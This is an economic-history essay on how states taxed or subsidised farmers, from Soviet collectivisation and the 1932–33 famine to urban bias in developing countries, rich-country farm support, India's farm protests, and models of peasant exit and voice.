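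*Primary Accumulation in the Soviet Transition* (Harrison, 1985) shows that the scissors were 56 per cent wider in 1925–26 than in 1913. But the state hardly profited, because the increased cost of running its factories used up the difference. It was trying to push industrial prices down, and by 1928–29 the plough in the example would have cost only 12.8 sacks.

Yevgeny Preobrazhensky, an economist allied with Leon Trotsky, wanted the state to use prices and taxes deliberately to fund industry. He argued that a socialist government with a few factories among 20 million farms could not finance much investment from its own profits, so it would have to take part of what the peasants produced. He called this "primary socialist accumulation" and thought the state would need to take more in a more backward country. Nikolai Bukharin, by then the leading defender of the NEP, replied that the peasants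 would stop selling, and that the state would then have to use force and would lose the goodwill of most of the population.

Economists still disagree about whether worse prices would have made peasants withdraw from the market. Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues (2014), in *The Industrialization and Economic Development of Russia*, write that peasants sold less food when industrial prices rose relative to farm prices in 1923. Millar (1981), in *Two Views on Soviet Collectivization of Agriculture*, thinks Bukharin was wrong about this, and that peasants responded mainly to the relative prices of different farm products. A family that needs a fixed sum for taxes, salt and kerosene may have to sell more food when food prices fall.

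Millar's distinction helps to explain the crisis of 1927–28, when grain deliveries to the state fell sharply although the price scissors were closing. Heavy public investment had given people more money than they could spend on the goods in the shops, so a peasant who sold grain might find nothing to buy. The government made matters worse by holding down the price of grain while the prices of meat, milk and vegetables rose, so peasants fed their grain to animals or grew something else.

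### How collectivisation ended the power to withhold

The government could have invested less or paid more for grain. Stalin ruled out both, and early in 1928 officials in the Urals and Siberia began taking grain by force. That July he said the peasants must pay a temporary "tribute" to industry. Bukharin called this "military-feudal exploitation" and lost his seat in the party's ruling Politburo the following year.

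Seizing grain from 20 million farms meant searching barns every year, and farmers who expected a search could plant less, as they had before 1921. The collective farm let the state avoid both problems. Members had to work common fields and put the harvest into a common store. The state took its share first, and the members divided what was left. The grain now belonged to the farm rather than the family, so keeping some back was theft, and from 1932 the courts could impose the death penalty for it.

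During collectivisation, peasants could still frighten the government into pausing, but could no longer make it change its policy. The first Five Year Plan, adopted in April 1929, expected up to a fifth of peasant households to join collective farms by 1933. In December 1929 Stalin launched an all-out drive to collectivise, and within three months officials had forced more than half of households to join. The secret police counted over 13,000 rural disturbances in 1930. Stalin called a retreat that March and many families left the farms, but he resumed the campaign in the autumn. By 1936 nine in ten households belonged to collective farms.

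The authorities also deported or imprisoned 381,000 families as "kulaks", meaning the richer peasants. Harrison points out that kulaks had traditionally led village opinion, so the campaign removed the people most likely to organise resistance and served as a warning to everyone else.

Many peasants slaughtered their animals rather than hand them over. This was also a form of withholding, but it ruined the peasants who did it. Many more animals died because the state had taken their fodder. The number of horses fell from 32 million in 1928 to 15 million in 1935. In 1931–32 the state collected nearly 23 million tons of grain from a poor harvest, more than twice as much as four years earlier, and left the villages with 33 million.

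### Did the state gain anything?

Millar noted in *Mass Collectivization and the Contribution of Soviet Agriculture* (1974) that scholars in both East and West generally assumed farming had made a large net contribution to industrialisation. By then, the Soviet economist A. A. Barsov had undermined this assumption with neglected archival data. Harrison called this a "bombshell" in *The Soviet Economy in the 1920s and 1930s* (1978).

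Barsov added up what agriculture sold to urban industry and subtracted what it bought. In 1928, at that year's prices, farmers sold goods worth 3.2 billion roubles and bought goods worth 4 billion, so industry was subsidising farming by 0.8 billion. But he thought these prices overvalued industrial goods twofold, relative to the labour that went into them. If the farmers' purchases were worth only 2 billion, farming was subsidising industry by 1.2 billion. His full calculation in "labour-adjusted" roubles also allowed for changes in productivity.

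| Net transfer from agriculture to industry | 1928 | 1929–31 average | 1932 | 1937–38 average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 1928 prices, billion roubles | −0.8 | −1.2 | −1.6 | not calculated |
| Labour-adjusted, billion roubles | 1.87 | 2.58 | 1.83 | 1.35 |
| Labour-adjusted, as a share of industrial investment | 54% | 37% | 18% | 16% |

Whether the peasants subsidised industry thus depends on which prices one considers fair, but by either measure they contributed no more in 1932 than before collectivisation. One reason is that the state had to supply tractors to replace the dead horses. Another is that food on the free market cost 30 times as much in 1932 as in 1928, while manufactured goods there cost less than seven times as much, so peasants who still had food to sell could charge townspeople a great deal.

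Few peasants did as well as Barsov's averages suggest, since these combine groups that were treated very unequally. In 1931 collective farms gave up goods that had taken nearly eight times as much labour to produce as the goods they received. State farms, which employed workers for wages, received more than they gave.

The historian Alec Nove doubted that anyone could measure these flows in an economy in such turmoil. R. W. Davies and S. G. Wheatcroft pointed out that Barsov had left out the village craftsmen, who had supplied farmers with many of their goods until collectivisation destroyed their trades.

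Saving rose from 14.8 per cent of national income in 1928 to 44.1 per cent in 1932. In 1975 Michael Ellman used Barsov's labour-adjusted figures to trace where the extra money came from. Growth in the industrial workforce accounted for 30 per cent of the increase in industrial accumulation. Lower wage costs, mostly due to falling real wages, accounted for 101 per cent, and agriculture for minus 31 per cent. On this account industrial workers paid for industrialisation, although millions of them had only recently left their villages.

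Millar and Ellman agreed that collectivisation had not increased the net surplus. Ellman thought it had still helped the state by bringing more grain, potatoes and labour into the towns. Millar replied that better grain prices and higher wages would have brought in food and labour with far less suffering, and he called collectivisation a mistake from which nobody gained, including the state. He also thought Lewis had misunderstood the Soviet case by accepting the old story of a squeezed peasantry, but that Lewis's model of surplus labour fits that case better than Preobrazhensky's theory.

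Harrison considers Millar too optimistic about the NEP. Investment on the scale Stalin wanted was becoming incompatible with the peasants' right to spend their income and eat their own food. A government that needed their consent would have had to industrialise more slowly.

In *A Reassessment of the Soviet Industrial Revolution*, the economic historian Robert Allen summarises a model of some fifty equations that he used to test how much collectivisation sped up growth. He simulated the same investment programme with and without it. Simulated output in 1939 was 364.6 billion roubles at 1937 prices with collectivisation, and 348.3 billion with the NEP's free market in food. Collectivisation therefore added only about 5 per cent, mainly by driving people into the towns faster.

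Yet Allen regards farming as a source of savings. The state bought food cheaply, sold it at much higher prices, and collected the difference as a turnover tax that paid for investment. In his simulations, an investment boom reduced peasants' incomes under collectivisation but not under the NEP. So the peasants did pay for industrialisation, but industry could have grown almost as fast without making them pay.

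Cheremukhin and colleagues measure "wedges", the gaps between how an economy uses its workers and how a frictionless market would use them. In tsarist Russia the wedge between farming and industry was equivalent to a tax of 1,050 per cent, mostly because industrial monopolies kept output low. Stalin's high production targets reduced this distortion, but productivity in both sectors fell below its old trend. The model implies that if Russia had removed the monopolies' effect and changed nothing else, manufacturing output would have been at least a third higher than Stalin achieved, so squeezing the peasants was not what made the economy grow.

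Zhuravskaya and colleagues, including Sergei Guriev, who co-wrote the wedge model, write that both Allen's work and this line of research suggest the NEP would probably have outperformed what actually happened. Allen's work supports this only if his simulated NEP is compared with actual output in 1939, which was 344.9 billion. His simulation of collectivisation comes out slightly ahead of his simulation of the NEP. The wedge model's result for the NEP depends on a guess about productivity growth. If productivity had grown by 2 per cent a year, as in Japan, the NEP would have done far better than Stalin's economy. At the tsarist rate of 0.5 per cent, Stalin's economy would have caught up by the end of the 1930s, though people would still have been better off under the NEP.

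None of these studies finds a large economic return on what the peasants lost. Ellman called much of their suffering "pure losses".

### The famine of 1932–33

The famine that followed caused the heaviest loss. Markevich and colleagues estimate that about seven million people died, some 40 per cent of them in Ukraine, while other estimates range from 5 million to 10.8 million. Kazakhstan lost the largest share of its population, with between 1 and 1.5 million deaths.

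The distribution of food was the decisive factor in the famine. Allen estimates that the country had about 2,022 calories per person per day in 1932, against 2,030 in 1929, when there was no famine. The 1932 harvest was poor, and Davies and Wheatcroft instead blamed bad weather and a fall in output. They argued that Ukraine suffered most because it was a major farming region.

Markevich and colleagues tested this with provincial data from Russia, Ukraine and Belarus, much of it from archives that opened after the Soviet collapse. They found that Ukraine had grown enough in 1932 to feed itself. Among provinces that produced similar amounts of grain, the state took more from those with more ethnic Ukrainians, and more people died there. The same pattern appears within Russia and Belarus. If Ukrainians had died at the same rate as other people, the famine would have killed 92 per cent fewer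 people in Ukraine and 77 per cent fewer across the three republics. Biased grain procurement explains about half of the difference in death rates between Ukrainians and others.

No records give famine deaths by ethnicity, so the researchers had to infer them from each area's population. Nor has anyone found an order from Stalin to starve Ukrainians. But the procurement figures are strong evidence of discrimination, and they are hard to reconcile with a famine caused mainly by weather. Ukrainians had resisted collectivisation especially strongly, which may be why the state treated them worse.

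In January 1933 Stalin ordered the police to stop peasants from leaving Ukraine and the Kuban region in search of food, while the towns still received bread. After the famine, farm output recovered much sooner than the rural population, and the government could increasingly get the harvest it needed with fewer peasants. It appears from the data to have sent extra tractors to replace the labour of those who had died.

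### Votes and passports

The Soviet constitution gave peasants less representation than townspeople until 1936. In the national Congress of Soviets, towns had one deputy for every 25,000 electors and the provinces one for every 125,000 inhabitants. Because the provincial figure included children, the real disadvantage was between two and three to one. Peasants who employed hired labour generally could not vote.

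The 1936 constitution gave all adults an equal and direct vote. By then collectivisation was almost complete, and each ballot listed a single approved candidate.

Peasants had no organisation of their own through which to object. The Bolsheviks had put the Socialist Revolutionary leaders on trial in 1922 and refused to allow a national peasant union. In 1930 the government began dissolving the village communes, which had divided up the land and managed local affairs for generations.

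Leaving was also difficult. From 1933 people needed an internal passport to live in most towns, and collective farmers generally did not receive one. They needed permission to leave, and some joked that the party's Russian initials stood for "second serfdom". Millions left anyway, because factories needed workers. State employment almost tripled between 1928 and 1940, and Allen finds that those who moved to the towns gained most from the decade's growth. The government decided in 1974 to give collective farmers passports, and took until 1981 to issue them all.

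Even at the height of its power over the villages, the state made some concessions, because the towns were short of food and this gave the peasants back a little leverage. In 1932 it let each family keep a small plot and sell the produce at market prices. By 1940 private plots and farms covered 13 per cent of the sown land but supplied 27 per cent of marketed farm output.

### From tribute to subsidy

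After Stalin died in 1953, his successors reversed the flow of money. They raised the prices the state paid for crops, introduced pensions and a minimum income for collective farmers, and increased agriculture's share of national investment from 11 per cent in 1940 to 19 per cent in the early 1980s.

Townspeople were at least as important a reason for these subsidies as farmers, who had not won them through elections. The government wanted people to eat better without paying more for food. When it raised meat and butter prices in 1962, workers in the city of Novocherkassk went on strike, and soldiers killed more than twenty people. The government then kept shop prices low, paid farms more, and covered the difference from the budget.

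### Mao's China

The Chinese Communists came to power in 1949 with a largely peasant army and soon adopted much of the Soviet system. In 1953 the state took control of the grain trade and set compulsory quotas at low prices. It moved farmers into collectives in the mid-1950s and into much larger communes in 1958. A household registration law that year required villagers to get official permission to move to a city. Registration also determined who received state food rations, so a villager who moved without permission had trouble getting food there.

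During the Great Leap Forward, Mao's industrial drive, forced transfers of food to the cities led to a famine that killed about 30 million people, according to a figure Menzies cites in *A Synthesis of the Lewis Development Model and Neoclassical Trade Models*. In China, unlike in the Soviet Union, ethnicity made little difference to who died. Markevich and colleagues note that death rates were high in the leadership's rural strongholds. Villagers who had supported the revolution had no protection once the party no longer needed their support to hold power.

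China's 1953 electoral law gave provinces one deputy in the National People's Congress, the national legislature, for every 800,000 people, and large cities one for every 100,000. A rural deputy could represent eight times as many people as an urban one. The legislature reduced the ratio to four to one in 1995 and abolished the difference in 2010. The Communist Party controlled nominations throughout, so even equal representation would have given villagers little independent influence. The government abolished the agricultural tax in 2006, before rural votes counted equally.

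## Why were farmers taxed where they were the majority and subsidised where they were few?

In the 1960s and 1970s many governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America took income from farmers, as communist governments did, but by keeping farm prices below world levels rather than by collectivising farms. Governments in Western Europe and Japan kept farm prices above world levels. Farmers tended to lose where they were most of the population and gain where they were a small minority, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that larger groups have more political power.

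In *Why Poor People Stay Poor* (1977), the British economist Michael Lipton named the first half of this pattern "urban bias", a systematic tilt of prices, taxes and spending towards cities at the expense of the countryside. He argued that the income gap between city and country was much larger in poor countries than it had been in Europe and Japan at a similar stage of development, and that governments were widening it. Ramesh's *Economics of Poverty* quotes his argument that the countryside had most of the poverty and most of the low-cost opportunities for growth, but the cities had most of the "articulateness, organization and power".

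### From the world price to the farm gate

In his 1981 book *Markets and States in Tropical Africa*, the political scientist Robert Bates described how African governments taxed farmers. Many had inherited marketing boards, state agencies with the sole right to buy a crop such as cocoa or cotton and sell it abroad. Colonial officials had said the boards would steady farmers' incomes by holding money back when world prices were high and paying it out when they fell. After independence, governments that wanted to build industry used the boards to hold money back every year.

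Suppose a tonne of cocoa sells for $1,000 at the port, and a dollar would cost 10 shillings if people could trade currency freely. Transport and handling cost 1,000 shillings, so competing buyers would pay the farmer about 9,000. Now suppose the government overvalues the currency by making exporters hand over their dollars for 7 shillings each. The board then gets only 7,000 shillings for the tonne. It spends 1,000 on transport and handling, keeps 2,000 and pays the farmer 4,000. The government also restricts imports to protect local factories, so a bicycle that would otherwise cost 1,000 shillings costs 1,500.

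| Shillings, except the last row | No intervention | With all three policies |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the tonne at the port | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Transport and handling | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Kept by the board | 0 | 2,000 |
| Paid to the farmer | 9,000 | 4,000 |
| Price of a bicycle | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Bicycles a tonne of cocoa will buy | 9 | 2.7 |

The farmer loses 70 per cent of what the cocoa could have bought, but the board's accounts show only the 2,000 shillings it kept. The farmer loses another 3,000 through the exchange rate, which goes to those allowed to buy dollars at the official rate, usually the government and firms with import licences. Farmers who grew food for the home market might never deal with a board, but they had to compete with imported food made cheap by the overvalued currency.

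### Why governments favoured the towns

Townspeople could threaten a government much faster than villagers could. In April 1979 the Liberian government proposed raising the price of rice, partly to encourage local farmers. Riots broke out in the capital, police killed at least 40 people, and the proposal was dropped. Soldiers overthrew the government a year later. Employers also wanted cheap food because, as Lewis explained, it keeps wages down, and in much of Africa the largest employer was the state.

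Farmers were also bad at lobbying. In *Revisiting African Agriculture*, Bates and Block (2013) explain this with the economist Mancur Olson's theory of collective action. A farmer who grows a tiny fraction of the country's cocoa gains almost nothing by campaigning for a better price, because every other grower gets the same price without helping. Organising people scattered over a large area is also expensive. But a factory that dominates its market gets most of the benefit of a tariff and can lobby for it without other firms' help.

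Governments made organising harder still by handing out selective favours. As Bates pointed out, a higher cocoa price rewards every grower, including supporters of the opposition, but a government can give a subsidised loan to one farmer and take it away again. Take a large grower who sells 10 tonnes a year. In the example, the board's margin costs this grower 20,000 shillings. If cheap fertiliser and credit return 15,000, a protest puts 15,000 at risk for an uncertain chance of recovering the rest. A neighbour who sells half a tonne loses 1,000 shillings and gets nothing back, but has less money and fewer connections with which to lead a protest. (Where leaders owned large farms themselves, as in Kenya, prices tended to be better.)

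### How much farmers lost

Krueger, Schiff and Valdés (1988), in *Agricultural incentives in developing countries*, measured these effects in 18 countries. They compared the price farmers received with the price at the border, allowing for transport and storage, and called the gap the direct effect of farm policy. They then estimated the indirect effect, which came mostly from industrial protection and overvalued currencies.

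*Krueger/Schiff/Valdés Revisited* (Anderson 2009) reports the original study's averages for roughly 1960 to 1984, leaving out Morocco. Direct policies lowered farmers' prices by 8 per cent and indirect ones by 23, for a total of about 30. The poorest countries in the sample, Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana and Zambia, lowered them by 52 per cent, while South Korea and Portugal, among the richest, raised them by 10 per cent. Indirect policies, which lowered prices about three times as much as direct ones, were also harder to protest against, since a farmer can see the marketing board's price but not what the exchange rate would otherwise have been.

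Anderson led a larger World Bank study of 75 countries, which covers more than 90 per cent of world farm output. Its main measure is the relative rate of assistance, which compares what policy does to farm prices with what it does to the prices of other tradable goods:

relative rate = 100 × [(100 + farm rate) ÷ (100 + non-farm rate) − 1]

In the cocoa example, the farm rate is −56 per cent and the non-farm rate, based on bicycles, is +50 per cent, so the relative rate is −70 per cent. A relative rate of zero would mean that policy treats the two sectors alike.

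| Relative rate of assistance, % | All developing countries | Africa | South Asia | China and Southeast Asia | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–64 | −52 | −15 | −52 | −59 | +21 |
| 1970–74 | −53 | −26 | −40 | −55 | +20 |
| 1980–84 | −41 | −13 | −33 | −43 | +38 |
| 1985–89 | −34 | −8 | +5 | −42 | +51 |
| 1990–94 | −18 | −17 | −16 | −26 | +45 |
| 2000–04 | +1 | −18 | +3 | +2 | +32 |

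The earliest Asian figures are partly guesswork, because Anderson had no price data for China before 1981 and assumed that earlier policy had been the same. The later trend is more certain. By 2004 the bias against farmers had disappeared on average, though not in Africa.

Slightly over half of the improvement since the mid-1980s came from governments lowering the protection they gave to industry. Farmers did not necessarily need more influence to gain from this, because many governments were liberalising trade in general, often under pressure from foreign lenders. There was also a good economic case for change. *Agriculture and the Macroeconomy* (Schiff and Valdés, 1998) reports that taxing agriculture had slowed growth across the whole economy.

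Support for farmers has reached a record in dollar terms. The OECD's *Agricultural Policy Monitoring and Evaluation 2026* (2026) puts it at more than $950 billion across 56 countries in 2025, nearly 15 per cent above 2023. But a few governments still hold farm prices down. According to the OECD's *Overview of agricultural policies and support* (2025), such policies cost farmers $179 billion a year in 2022–24, and India accounted for 83 per cent of this implicit tax.

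### Why the money changed direction

People spend a smaller share of their income on food as they grow richer, so farming shrinks relative to the rest of the economy and people leave it for other work. In high-income countries, farming now employs less than 4 per cent of workers. This shift changes how much revenue a government can raise by taxing farmers and how much it costs to subsidise them.

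In a country with 100 workers, 80 of them farmers, giving each farmer $100 a year would cost each of the other 20 workers $400, while giving each of those 20 workers $100 would cost each farmer only $25. If only 4 of the 100 are farmers, the same farm subsidy costs each of the other workers about $4, while giving each of them $100 would cost each farmer $2,400. Farmers then have a great deal to fight for, and nobody else has much reason to resist. A few farmers are also easier to organise than millions of smallholders, particularly once they have telephones and cooperatives.

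Higher food prices also matter less to richer families. If a poor family spends 60 per cent of its income on food and buys it almost directly from farmers, a 20 per cent rise in farm prices costs it 12 per cent of its income. A rich family might spend 10 per cent of its income on food, with only a fifth of that reaching the farmer, so the same rise would cost it 0.4 per cent.

Lewis used Japan as an example of taxing farmers to pay for investment, but its government now supplies more than 35 per cent of farmers' gross receipts, according to *Las ayudas a la agricultura subieron casi un 15% en dos años* (Ruíz Simón, 2026). Rice growers received the most support. Across the OECD's members, policy provided four out of every five dollars that rice producers received in 1986, equivalent to a domestic price five times the world price.

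Japanese farmers' votes also carried more weight than those of city dwellers. People moved to the cities after the war, but parliament was slow to redraw the electoral districts, and in the 1972 election a vote in the most over-represented rural district counted for almost five times as much as one in the most crowded urban district. The farm cooperatives, which almost every farm household belonged to, delivered the rural votes to the ruling Liberal Democratic Party. China's electoral law at the time gave more weight to urban votes.

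Consumers tolerate high food prices only up to a point. In 2025 rice in Japanese shops cost roughly twice as much as a year earlier, and the agriculture minister had to resign after saying he never bought rice because supporters gave him so much.

European farmers still receive subsidies, but support in the European Union fell from nearly 30 per cent of farm receipts in 2000–02 to 17.4 per cent in 2023–25, even though the number of farmers was also falling. Governments had moved much of the cost from food prices to the EU budget, where others competing for the money could see it. Offering the old rates to the new member states in eastern Europe would also have been very expensive.

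European farmers can still defeat a policy they dislike. In early 2024, after farmers in several countries had blocked roads with tractors, the European Commission withdrew a proposal to halve pesticide use and loosened the environmental conditions attached to farm payments. These concessions are better evidence of farmers' political influence than the subsidies are.

Governments that faced no competitive elections have also subsidised farmers. South Korea was protecting its rice farmers well before it became a democracy in 1987, and the Soviet Union subsidised its farms. In China, support has roughly tripled since 2000–02, to 13.5 per cent of farm receipts, slightly above the OECD average. Chinese leaders worry about rural unrest and dependence on imported grain, and either would be a reason to subsidise farmers even without competitive elections.

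In 2009 Anderson saw two possible explanations for the record. Governments might have learned from their mistakes, in which case rates of assistance everywhere would converge on zero. Or countries might simply move from taxing farmers to protecting them as they grow richer, so that poor countries' rates would rise past zero. China's rate has since done so. But income explains only about a sixth of the variation in Anderson's data, so it is a poor guide to any one country. American farmers, for example, get about 8 per cent of their receipts from policy, while Icelandic farmers get 52 per cent.

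### Did votes help?

The political scientist Ashutosh Varshney accepted that large, scattered rural populations are bad at lobbying, but argued in a 1995 book on India that their size gives them power in elections. A politician who needs a majority in a country of farmers has to win farmers' votes. Varshney also saw a limit to this power. Rural Indians vote according to caste and religion as well as economic interest, so no party can unite them behind higher crop prices alone.

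India held competitive elections for almost the whole period of Anderson's study, so elections alone cannot explain both the heavy bias against South Asian farmers in the 1960s and its disappearance by 2004. The figures behind the relative rate suggest that elections helped farmers in a more limited way. In the late 1960s, farm policy raised farmers' average prices by about 4 per cent in South Asia but cut them by 43 per cent in China and Southeast Asia. South Asian farmers lost out mainly because industrial protection raised the prices of other goods by 118 per cent. Perhaps their votes protected them from visible taxes on farming but not from the less visible burden of industrial protection, though even in South Asia growers of export crops did badly.

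African countries offer a cleaner test because many introduced competitive elections within a few years, around 1990. Bates and Block compared each country with itself before and after the change, allowing for its existing trend and for events that affected all countries in a given year. After competitive presidential elections began, farm output was 7 to 9 per cent higher. Productivity, meaning output from the same land, labour and other inputs, grew about half a percentage point a year faster. Productivity growth had not been rising beforehand, so a farming boom probably did not cause the elections.

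Bates and Block's evidence on prices is less solid. Electoral competition was associated with a smaller bias against farmers, and the effect was about three times as large where 80 per cent of people were rural as where 60 per cent were. But once they allowed for each country's trend, only one of their two measures of competition still showed a clear effect. On the other measure, better relative prices accounted for only 14 per cent of the gain in productivity, even in very rural countries. They suggest that roads, schools, new seeds and greater freedom for private traders explain much of the rest.

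Anderson's averages also show no improvement in Africa, where the relative rate was −17 per cent in 1990–94 and −18 per cent in 2000–04, by which time competitive elections were common. These averages give most weight to the biggest producers, so they may hide improvements in smaller countries, but African voters clearly did not end urban bias immediately. *Does It Matter How Much The Government Helps Agriculture?*, which summarises a 2022 paper by Nathan Hendricks and colleagues, confirms that reducing the bias made African farms more productive.

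Votes may also do little for people whose support a leader can count on. Kasara (2007), in *Tax Me If You Can*, examined 50 pairs of African countries and cash crops and found that farmers from the head of state's own ethnic group paid higher taxes than other farmers, contrary to the usual assumption that leaders reward their own people. Kasara links heavy taxes to a lack of alternatives, and a farmer is unlikely to switch to a rival ethnic group's candidate over the price of coffee. However, democracies taxed farmers less, which agrees with Bates and Block.

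### India's farm protests

In September 2020 the Indian government hurried three farm laws through parliament. They let private traders buy crops outside the regulated wholesale markets, set rules for contracts between farmers and companies, and relaxed limits on stockpiling food. Many economists expected farmers to gain from having more buyers. Farmers in the northern states of Punjab and Haryana expected the regulated markets to decline and feared that the government would then stop buying their wheat and rice at guaranteed minimum prices.

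Tens of thousands of them drove to the edge of Delhi that November and camped on the highways for a year. Farmers' unions counted about 700 deaths among the protesters, many from illness or cold. The Supreme Court suspended the laws in January 2021. In November 2021, Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced their repeal, three months before elections in Punjab and Uttar Pradesh, two states where the protests had support.

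The timing fits Varshney's theory, but the protesters were not typical of rural India. An official committee estimated in 2015 that only 6 per cent of Indian farmers sold to the government at the guaranteed prices, and Punjab and Haryana had far more than their share of them. The protesters were relatively prosperous, had strong unions and tractors, stood to lose a great deal, and lived within a day's drive of the capital. In Olson's terms, they were more like European farmers than like most other Indian farmers.

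They have had less success in winning new concessions. When the protesters went home in December 2021, they were still demanding a law to guarantee minimum prices, and the government had agreed only to set up a committee. When farmers set out for Delhi again in February 2024, police stopped them at the Haryana border with concrete barriers and tear gas. They camped there without winning the guarantee until March 2025, when Punjab's government, which had earlier supported them, sent police to clear the sites.

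The government banned wheat exports in 2022 and exports of ordinary white rice in 2023 to keep food cheap. The bans cost farmers far more than the three laws were likely to, but no protest on the scale of 2020 followed. The losses were spread across grain growers all over the country, and hundreds of millions of voters, including landless villagers, buy their rice.

### Was it really town against country?

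This points to a weakness in Lipton's thesis, because neither city dwellers nor rural people share a single interest. When food prices fall, a village labourer who buys food gains and a large landowner who sells it loses. Critics replied that rural elites held much political power and that policy had often favoured them. Lipton himself had noticed that farm aid tended to go to big landowners growing food for the cities. The thesis also explains little about the urban poor, who got cheaper bread while the profits from tariffs and import licences went to factory owners and officials.

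*The continuing debate about urban bias* reviews further objections. Many families have members in both town and village, such as a son in town who sends money to parents on the farm, so a policy that helps the town may help the village too. Urban economists add that firms are more productive when they cluster, which could justify spending more on towns without any bias. John Kenneth Galbraith accepted much of Lipton's evidence but thought industry was vital to reducing mass poverty.

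These objections do not account for the price data, since it is hard to see how paying a cocoa farmer less than half the world price made cities more efficient. They apply better to public spending, which has no equivalent of the border price to show how much a village should receive.

### When being few was an advantage

Being a small group helped farmers in rich countries partly because nobody wanted to take their place, and partly because everyone else could afford to subsidise them. It did not help the San in Botswana or the Cherokee in Georgia.

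Farmers were also more likely to get support if they competed with imports. A government can support such farmers with a tariff, which raises revenue and which shoppers pay without noticing, but supporting exporters takes public money. In 2000–04 policy raised the prices of import-competing farm goods in high-income countries by 51 per cent, and those of exported farm goods by only 7 per cent. New Zealand, whose farmers export most of what they produce, abolished nearly all its farm subsidies after 1984. Its farmers were just as few and as well organised as Europe's, but the government was short of money, and the Labour Party, which had just won power, depended little on rural votes.

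Farmers in rich countries no longer had much economic leverage. Japan imports more than half of its calories, and its consumers would pay less for rice if it imported more. Its farmers relied instead on votes, organisation, public sympathy and a national wish not to depend entirely on foreign food. They are one of the better examples of a group that kept its political influence after the economy had largely stopped needing its work. Even so, the number of people working mainly on their own farms in Japan fell from about 2.4 million in 2000 to 1.1 million in 2024, when their average age was 69.

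## Could peasants protect themselves by withdrawing from the market?

Unlike Japanese rice growers, most peasants in the past could not rely on votes, but many had land that fed them. When a ruler or trader demanded too much, they could stop selling or move away. Hirschman illustrated this kind of exit with Rousseau's savage, who exchanges a few blows over his dinner and, if he loses, looks for another elsewhere. Hirschman thought the possibility of exit could make leaders listen to complaints, but he worried that if exit were easy, too few discontented people would stay to complain.

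### When does a threat to leave work?

Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, turn Hirschman's idea into a game between a citizen and a government. Suppose a ruler imposes a new tax that takes 10 sacks of grain from a farmer. The farmer can accept this quietly, leave, or complain. Complaining takes time and carries risk, which together are as bad for him as losing 2 sacks. If he complains, the ruler either returns the grain or ignores him. If the ruler ignores him, the farmer must then decide whether to stay or leave.

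If staying quietly is worth 0 to the farmer, leaving is worth 3, because he would live slightly better in the hills than as a taxpayer. Keeping him is worth 15 to the ruler, who needs his labour and his sons for the army. If the ruler ignores the complaint, the farmer will leave and the ruler will have only the 10 sacks. If the ruler returns the grain, he keeps the farmer, who is worth 15 to him, so he returns it. The farmer can foresee this, so he complains and ends up with 10 − 2 = 8.

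Now suppose that keeping the farmer is worth only 5 sacks to the ruler, perhaps because the ruler has hired foreign soldiers. The ruler would rather have the 10 sacks. The farmer's threat to leave is as credible as before, but it no longer changes the ruler's decision, so the farmer leaves without complaining.

| Value to the farmer of leaving | Value to the ruler of keeping him | What happens | Farmer gets | Ruler gets |
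|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | He complains and the ruler returns the grain | 8 | 15 |
| 3 | 5 | He leaves without complaining | 3 | 10 |
| −5 | 15 | He stays and says nothing | 0 | 25 |
| 9 | 15 | He leaves, although the ruler would have given way | 9 | 10 |

A ruler can ignore a farmer who has nowhere else to go, even if the ruler badly needs him. A quiet population is therefore poor evidence that a government is strong. Clark and colleagues cite East Germany, which most observers thought stable until 1989, when its citizens found a way to leave for the West.

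The game leaves out threats other than withdrawal, such as rioting. In 1979, crowds in Liberia rioted over the price of rice, and the government gave way to them.

It also treats the citizen as one person. Gehlbach (2006), in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, asks when people gain by organising. Suppose peasants and a ruler divide a harvest of 100 sacks. If the peasants left, they would get 30 and the ruler would get 10. If they stay but are unorganised, the ruler offers them 30, which is just enough to keep them. If they organise, they can bargain over the 60 sacks that would be lost if they left, and an even split of those raises their total to 60. They gain by organising if the effort it takes is worth less to them than the extra 30 sacks.

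If the ruler could get 60 sacks without the peasants, only 10 would be left to bargain over. The peasants would get 35 sacks if they organised and 30 if they didn't, so they would have little reason to organise.

In this model, peasants who can leave get roughly what they would have if the ruler left them alone. Only organised peasants help to set the terms, which is closer to political voice. Gehlbach adds that rulers have good reason to suppress organisation but may or may not want to block exit. Blocking exit lets them offer people less, but letting the discontented go makes those who stay less likely to organise.

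### Peoples who kept out of reach

James C. Scott's *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009) describes people in the uplands from Vietnam's central highlands to north-eastern India who relied on exit for centuries. Scott, a political scientist, argued that many of these hill peoples descended from people who had fled the rice-growing kingdoms in the valleys to escape taxes, conscription, slavery and war. Outsiders had usually seen them as primitive groups whom civilisation had not yet reached.

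The valley kings had plenty of land but few people, so they raided for captives, and steep country made raiding difficult. Some crops also helped peasants protect themselves. Cassava can stay in the ground for a year or more, and soldiers who want it have to dig it up, while rice ripens above ground all at once, where a tax collector can count it.

The historian Victor Lieberman objected that the written record contains little evidence of mass flight into the hills. He also pointed out that people in the interior of Borneo lived in much the same way with no powerful kingdom nearby to escape. Shifting cultivation may simply suit steep forest. Other historians noted that hill peoples traded constantly with the valleys and sometimes built states of their own. Scott is convincing that life in the hills was hard to tax, but it is much less clear that people chose it for that reason.

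On either view, the hill peoples gained a good deal of freedom from the valley kingdoms but had no part in governing them. Scott thought his argument stopped applying after about 1950, when roads, aircraft and telephones brought the hills within reach of governments.

### Why scarce labour led to serfdom in Russia but not in England

Rulers who were short of people could also stop them from leaving. Domar's *The Causes of Slavery* (1969) explains why they might want to. Where good land is free, a man can earn about as much on his own farm as he could produce for a landlord. A landlord who pays him enough to stay therefore has nothing left over. Domar concluded that a country can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work, but never all three. The northern United States had free land and free farmers, so it had few large landlords.

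Russia's rulers depended on landlords to fight for them, because they could not raise enough tax to pay soldiers and gave them estates instead. Between 1492 and 1595 Russia spent about 50 years at war with Poland-Lithuania and Sweden alone. After it began conquering the Volga region in 1552, peasants left the centre of the country for the better soil there. Magnates could attract peasants with privileges and protection, so they favoured free movement. Ordinary soldiers with estates kept losing workers to the magnates and wanted the government to stop peasants from leaving. The government gradually did so. Peasants had been free before 1550, but a century later they were serfs.

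These peasants had a credible exit and a ruler who needed them, which are the game's two requirements. But in the game, the value of leaving is fixed, whereas the Russian government was able to reduce it.

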